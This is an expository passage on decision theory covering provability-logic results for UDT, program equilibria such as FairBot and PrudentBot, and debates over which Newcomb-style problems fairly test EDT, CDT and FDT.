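The theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, there are finitely many true axioms that the agent can add to Peano arithmetic so that it gets the best outcome any agent could get there. The proof has four steps:

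1. In an extensional problem, each act has one outcome. Add a true axiom, φ, that specifies the outcome of every act.
2. The agent can use φ to prove that the best act leads to its outcome, so the search ends there at the latest.
3. Suppose the search ends earlier, with a proof that some act leads to an even better outcome. The agent does that act, and since all its axioms are true, it gets that outcome.
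4. But no agent can get a better outcome than the best act provides, so this can't happen.

Adding φ requires no new logical machinery, because a system with the extra axiom proves Q exactly when Peano arithmetic proves φ → Q.

Evil problems are provably extensional, so the theorem applies to them. If an evil problem targets UDT with plain Peano arithmetic, a version of UDT with the right additional axiom wins. Another evil problem targets that stronger agent, and winning it requires further axioms.

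The theorem shows that an agent given φ won't be misled by spurious proofs, though one could object that φ gives the agent the payoff table and that choosing the best row of a table is easy. Later versions assume less. At Christiano's suggestion, Fallenstein proved that UDT does at least as well as any rival theory in a provably extensional problem if its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that the axioms don't have to be about the problem at all. It is enough to add a consistency axiom from a sequence that starts with the consistency of Peano arithmetic, then the consistency of the resulting system, and so on. How strong the axiom has to be depends on the problem.

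### Problems that predict the agent by proof

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire showed that the theorem doesn't extend to problems that predict the agent instead of running it. He considered two universes:

- In the first, the outcome is good if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does act 1.
- In the second, it is good if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does act 2.

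A theory can win the first universe by always doing act 1, or the second by always doing act 2, but no theory can win both. The universe appears in a theory only inside boxes. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every boxed statement would be true and the theory would do the same act in both universes. Therefore, if a theory does act 1 in the first universe and act 2 in the second, Peano arithmetic must be consistent. For a theory to win both, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that the theory does these two acts. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

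Extra axioms change what the agent can prove, but they don't help, because the boxed statements would still all be true if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. The example is also harder to dismiss than an evil problem, because the same two universes defeat every theory and neither was designed with a particular theory in mind. So it matters in Newcomb's problem whether the predictor runs the agent's program or looks for a proof of what it will return, even if both predictors are always right about the agents they have studied.

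### Two programs that read each other

A predictor that looks for proofs about the agent can itself be an agent making a choice. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. The machine games of Halpern and Pass don't allow this access. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

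*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program under the name CliqueBot. Tennenholtz had used the same program, and J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had discovered it before him. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, so neither gains by switching. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary game theory predicts mutual defection.

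But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that is written slightly differently. A more flexible program might simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, address this kind of regress with an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

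When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for a proof about the other, and it seems equally consistent for both to defect. Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A mean that one FairBot cooperates and B that the other does:

1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if both A and B are provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
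4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. In both cases, a program makes a sentence true by acting on a proof of it. Whether this helps depends on which proofs the program searches for, and FairBot searches for proofs of cooperation.

The FairBots don't have to share any code. They can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different formal systems. A version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs gives the same result when each program searches only through proofs up to a large enough length.

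FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, since this requires showing that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

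| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

PrudentBot's decision depends on what its opponent would do in a match that may never take place. Barasz and colleagues study programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. They prove that such a program can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot only if it considers more than how the opponent treats it.

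These programs treat two opponents alike if the opponents provably act alike against everyone, even if their code differs. CliqueBot therefore doesn't belong to the class. This condition resembles extensionality but is weaker, because it applies only when the opponents' behaviour is provably the same.

There is still no best program to submit, because for any program X, an opponent could cooperate with everyone except X. Within the class of programs that rely on proofs, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. Other programs cooperate only on the basis of proofs in stronger and stronger systems, and any program in the class that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some of them. Barasz and colleagues think a program is unlikely to meet a TrollBot by chance, but they have no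 formal standard by which PrudentBot is optimal. They also warn against applying their results directly to people, companies or governments, which can't exchange perfectly reliable copies of their source code.

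## When a problem is a fair test of a decision theory

Every decision theory does badly in some problem, so one bad result doesn't refute a theory by itself. Yet one of the best-known arguments about Newcomb's problem, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", starts from the bad result that people who take both boxes usually end up much poorer than people who take one.

### What the taunt assumes

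The philosopher Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), sets out two versions of the argument behind this question. The simpler one is:

1. Taking one box has the highest expected return ($990,000 compared with $11,000, if the predictor is right 99% of the time).
2. An act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return.
3. So only taking one box is rational.

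"Expected return" here means the average payoff given that the agent does the act. EDT maximises exactly this quantity, so the second premise assumes that EDT is right. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents that follow EDT are richer on average than agents that follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
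3. So CDT's advice is irrational.

Causal decision theorists accept the first premise but explain it differently. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that people who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that if someone is good at predicting people and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. He preferred the word "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before anyone chooses. James Joyce defended a similar view in 1999, arguing that an agent who follows CDT makes the best of her situation.

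Wells illustrates the reply with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes the day before the choice and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if they are blue. Each month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue soon has far more money, but only because the observer rewards blue eyes, and Blue still forgoes $1,000 a month by taking only one box. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that people who take one box tend to have, those people are rich for the same reason as Blue, because they have the property that the predictor rewards.

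Green knows the colour of Green's eyes, so taking both boxes is no evidence about what the observer did, and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking both boxes too. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the result of the scan, so its choice is evidence about that result. The two theories disagree about whether the contents of the closed box are part of the agent's circumstances or vary with its choice. Whether the rich had better opportunities or made better choices depends on the answer.

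In *Riches and Rationality*, a causal agent called Chloe complains to an evidential agent called Erica that comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Ahmed tests this defence against Frankfurt cases, in which someone would step in if the agent were about to choose differently, and argues that some of these cases are also Newcomb problems. Anyone who says that Chloe lacked Erica's opportunities must then accept that agents in Frankfurt cases have certain opportunities, even though they seem unable to act differently.

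Lewis wanted to turn the taunt against EDT and found that he couldn't. He imagined a predictor who convincingly announces that he will leave $1,000,000 for whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. If that were taking one box, anyone who took one box would almost certainly find the million, so EDT would recommend it after all. The same happens if it were taking both. If EDT were indifferent, the predictor would never leave the million, and taking both would be better by $1,000. All three possibilities are contradictory, so no such predictor can exist. An evidential agent can miss a fortune of this kind only unexpectedly, whereas a causal agent in Newcomb's problem expects to miss it. Lewis called the result a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its view of what the riches prove.

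EDT's followers aren't always the richest, though. An evidential agent that could look inside the closed box would pay a fee not to, just as it would pay for a blindfold in the transparent version of the problem. Someone who looks and takes one box anyway ends up richer because they save the fee. Wells calls taking one box after looking insane, but FDT recommends it when the agent sees a full box. Anyone who thinks the richest agents are the most rational therefore has a better argument for FDT than for EDT.

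### Rewarding an act and rewarding a method

Some problems clearly reward irrationality. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a minimal level. People below that level would be better off, but this is no reason to think that rational people reason badly. Causal decision theorists claim that Newcomb's predictor, like this demon, rewards irrationality.

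Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This rule is bad in most problems but does very well in a contest whose predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it. An agent that picks the same option because it has the highest expected utility gets nothing. They agree that such a contest proves nothing in favour of the rule, but deny that Newcomb's problem is similar, because Newcomb's predictor bases the reward only on which boxes the agent will take. An alphabetical agent would also get the million, because "one box" comes before "two boxes", and so would an agent that takes one box out of habit.

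They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Rewarding or punishing a prediction of that behaviour is allowed. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, but these problems are not:

- A mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would follow EDT.
- A mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whatever they do now.

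The toxin puzzle is fair if the scanner predicts whether the person will drink the toxin. It isn't fair if the scanner detects only an intention to drink, because two people who both don't drink can receive different amounts of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem. They hope that one theory does at least as well as all its rivals in fair problems, and report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They also argue that "this problem rewards irrationality" isn't enough to dismiss a new theory. People have independent reasons to distrust the alphabetical rule, and the smoking lesion gives them a reason to distrust EDT, but whether FDT is rational is the question at issue. A causal decision theorist may think that there are independent reasons to distrust FDT too, such as Schwarz's objection that it recommends refusing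 to pay a blackmailer one dollar even when refusing means ruin.

A commenter on the forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests another reasonable meaning of "fair", under which Newcomb's problem is biased against CDT because the predictor punishes people for picking the option that is causally most useful in their situation. The predictor does punish the act that CDT recommends, but she would punish it just as much in someone who chose it by tossing a coin that she could foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed definition captures this difference between Newcomb's problem and the alphabetical contest, but it doesn't show that a causal decision theorist has to care about it.

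### Problems that strain the definition

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a game that seems to meet the definition of fairness but is plainly rigged against one agent. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same act as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a causal or evidential agent might win. The game seems fair under the definition because the copy's act is already fixed, so the punishment depends only on what the agent does, as in the evil problems that Fallenstein constructed in provability logic.

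They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a causal agent's result in the corresponding game, "act differently from a copy of this causal agent". Each agent loses its own game. But they don't know how to find the corresponding problem in general, or whether one always exists. Without such a method, they can't define exactly the class of problems in which FDT is supposed to be best.

A different difficulty arises in the thought experiment Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and learn the forecast before it chooses. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever the forecast was. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but she may be able to work out by a short argument that the agent will reason this way. If so, she leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.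 A less powerful agent that can't work out the forecast might take one box and get $1,000,000.

How much an agent computes can also affect the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor can follow programs for up to a million steps, and forecasts that any program that runs longer will take both boxes. If one program takes one box after a thousand steps and another takes one box after a billion, the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. The two programs act alike, so this version isn't fair, even though the predictor is only trying to forecast an act.

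The usual version of Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity, because it doesn't specify which agents make up the 1% that the predictor gets wrong. The problem is fair if her mistakes are random, since two agents that act alike then have the same chance of finding the million, but it is unfair if she mostly misjudges agents that think for a long time. Real predictors probably find some ways of thinking harder to predict than others, so a strict definition of fairness would exclude most problems that involve them. A looser definition could allow small differences in how accurately she predicts different agents, but someone would have to choose the limit.

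The requirement that only behaviour in the problem at hand should matter also excludes some pairs of mirror-image problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* discusses Newcomb's Revenge, in which a predictor offers $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 if the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A causal agent gets $1,001,000 and a functional agent gets $1,000. This assumes that the agent in the predictor's simulation believes it is facing the ordinary problem. If the simulated agent knew about Newcomb's Revenge, FDT would also recommend taking both boxes in the simulated problem. In Newcomb's Apology, the predictor adds the million if the agent would take one box in the ordinary problem, and the two payoffs swap.

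The post proposes giving every problem a weight and adding up each theory's results. If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, they cancel out, as do a prize for using CDT and a prize for using FDT. Only the fair problems then affect the ranking. This is a reason to concentrate on fair problems without calling the others illegitimate, but it depends heavily on the equal weights. An agent that expected to meet more people who reward CDT than who reward FDT would have no reason to weight those problems equally.

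### A case against evidential decision theory

Wells wanted a case in which evidential agents end up poorer even though everyone has the same opportunities. In the example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it.

After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light:

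| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | light on | on or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | on or off, by a coin toss | light off |

The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box. If it would rather decide without looking, it must pay $2,000.

Suppose the forecasts are perfect and the light is on. If an evidential agent pays for the box, the forecast was that it would pay, and with that forecast the light is on only when the box contains the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the light would be on for certain with a cheque and half the time with an invoice, so the probability of a cheque is 2/3. Taking the box for free is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning with the light off gives the second column:

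| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

The evidential agent pays for the box whatever it sees. It can foresee this before it looks, when it would still prefer to take the box for free. At that point, the cheque and the invoice are equally likely whatever the agent does, so paying for the box is worth ½ × $3,000 − ½ × $7,000 = −$2,000 and taking it for free is worth ½ × $6,000 − ½ × $4,000 = $1,000. The agent therefore pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. Wells shows that the agent makes the same choices if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

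A causal agent looks at the light and takes the box for free, because paying for the box would leave the agent $3,000 worse off whatever the box contains. The agent gains $1,000 on average. An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start does equally well, since none of its policies can change what is in the box.

One objection is that the evidential agent loses money only because it can't bind itself to take the box for free after looking. Wells replies that the causal agent can't bind itself either, so this inability doesn't explain why the evidential agent does worse.

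*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* argues that Wells's claim is not true in any single decision problem. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. The matter isn't closed, because the result depends on which agents are compared. Among agents that see the light on, those that pay for the box average $3,000 and those that take it for free average $2,667. Those that pay also do better among agents that see the light off. Causal agents do better only in a comparison that begins before anyone has seen the light.

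Wells accepts an objection of this kind to an earlier case by Arntzenius. In that case, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor tells it whether it will win its bet. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It loses an average of 70 cents a game, while an agent that always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents. But among agents that have heard the same message, those that bet on the Red Sox do better. Wells thinks his own case is stronger because the evidential agent pays the fee before it learns anything, and because the causal agent's choice doesn't depend on what it expects to do.

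### A case against causal decision theory

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer can buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this.

Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains $3 with a probability of only 25%. The seller's average profit on a sale is

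$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

An evidential agent expects to lose 25 cents on average if it buys a box, so it buys nothing. A causal agent uses its probabilities for what the seller has already done. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted a purchase of the first or second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. By the causal agent's calculation, buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so it buys one.

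Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this more damaging than Newcomb's problem because the buyer could have kept its money by doing nothing. Someone can always design a problem that pays users of a rival theory more, but Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think this gives a general way to make agents lose money they were free to keep. The offer is also fair in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because the seller responds only to a prediction of what the buyer will do.

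The loss becomes certain if the seller adds an earlier offer. She makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and, like any outside observer, expects to lose 25 cents on it. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller can profit by predicting only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal decision theorist might make that a rational buyer would be too unpredictable. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer finds the money 45% of the time, so she makes about 5 cents a sale on average, and a causal buyer still values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more. People aren't very good at being unpredictable. Oesterheld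 and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds against people.

Tossing a coin would protect the buyer from the original offer, but CDT never requires a coin toss. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she sees one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several changes to CDT:

- An agent that accepts only ratifiable choices gets no help without a coin that the seller can't foresee, because buying either box makes the other look better and buying neither makes both look good.
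- An agent that follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday refuses to pay the 20 cents, but it still buys a box if Tuesday's offer is the only one.
- An agent that uses several probability distributions and judges each act by the worst of them buys nothing, since each box is probably empty under one of them. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The last change requires the smallest concession from someone who wants to keep taking both boxes, though the agent no longer has a single set of probabilities.

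The causalist can also defend the purchase. An evidential buyer declines, and the seller has a 75% chance of having predicted this and put $3 in both boxes. If so, the buyer gives up a certain profit of $2. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it is equally strong here. It doesn't justify paying the 20 cents, which the causal buyer pays because, by its own calculation on Monday, it expects to lose.

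The evidential agent in Wells's case also pays to avoid its own later choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this kind of disagreement over time can be excusable if something happens between the two decisions, such as the agent seeing what is in a box. By this standard, Wells's agent has an excuse because it would see the light between its decisions, but the causal buyer has none because nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. A causal decision theorist may not accept the standard, since the light tells the agent nothing that should make it want to pay $3,000 for a free box.

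### Imposing a theory on a population

These disputes often rely on a measure of success that nobody has stated. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Arvid Sjölander proposes an explicit one. A policy-maker wonders which decision theory to promote through education or regulation. If U(d) is the utility that a person would get if everyone's decision theory were d, the policy-maker should choose the d with the highest average,

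E(U(d)).

Sjölander also defines a new "personal decision theory", which tells people to do the act they believe would be best for them in particular. He reads CDT as telling them to do the act that would have the best average effect in the population. Suppose smoking would be better for 60% of people and not smoking would be better for the other 40%, and each person gets 1 from the better choice and 0 from the worse one. Everyone smokes under CDT, for an average of 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory only the 60% who benefit from smoking do so, and the average is 1.

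He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, on two assumptions:

1. The beliefs that each theory uses are correct.
2. A person's decision theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

The first assumption is very demanding for personal decision theory, because each person has to know exactly what would happen to them after each act. Unsurprisingly, people with this knowledge do best. The advantage over CDT also depends on reading CDT as a theory about population averages. An ordinary causal agent uses its own probabilities, so someone who knows that smoking would be bad for them wouldn't smoke. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT this way.

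Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, since a person's decision theory may influence the forecast as well as the act. The proofs then don't apply, and Sjölander calculates the averages directly. With the usual sums,

E(U(d)) = $1,000 × P(takes both) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(forecast of both)),

where both probabilities are the ones that would hold if everyone followed d. CDT and personal decision theory lead everyone to take both boxes, and EDT leads everyone to take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a forecast of two boxes. CDT does better if Δ is less than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or one in a thousand.

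| Probability of a two-box forecast | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% under EDT, 99% under CDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 60% under both | $400,000 | $401,000 |

The first row fits a predictor who can detect the effects of a change in people's decision theory, perhaps from brain activity. The second row fits a predictor who uses only facts such as age and sex. A theory that randomises can beat both if the forecast responds weakly to a small chance of taking both boxes and strongly to a large one.

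Sjölander also assumes that two theories that always lead to the same act get the same forecasts. This assumption is close to the fairness condition of Yudkowsky and Soares. The alphabetical contest violates it, but Newcomb's problem need not. If Newcomb's problem satisfies it, FDT does exactly as well as EDT whenever both lead everyone to take one box. His second assumption is stricter, and rules out Newcomb's problem whenever the forecast depends on the theory. Both assumptions are natural ways of saying that only the act should matter, but they can give different answers about whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test.

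### Whether the measure already contains the answer

The policy-maker's measure is exact, but its result depends on when the policy takes effect. If people adopt the new theory before the predictor examines them, Δ may be large and EDT does better. If they adopt it after she has filled the boxes, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. A causal decision theorist could accept both results, since even a causal agent would commit itself to taking one box before the forecast. But the agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose after the forecast, and a measure that starts earlier is about what to teach people.

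Comparing individual agents doesn't avoid the problem. As with the blackmail letter, the result depends on whether the comparison includes all agents or only those in the same position, and each side can call the other's comparison unfair. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues more generally that theories define expected utility differently, so each is best by its own definition.

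The cases with a fee are harder to dismiss in this way, because the agent that loses money judges its choices by its own theory throughout, not by a rival's. Before the light, Wells's evidential agent expects its later choice to be a mistake, and so does the causal buyer on Monday. Each can still say that the later choice will be right when it is made, but then it has to explain why it would pay to prevent that choice.
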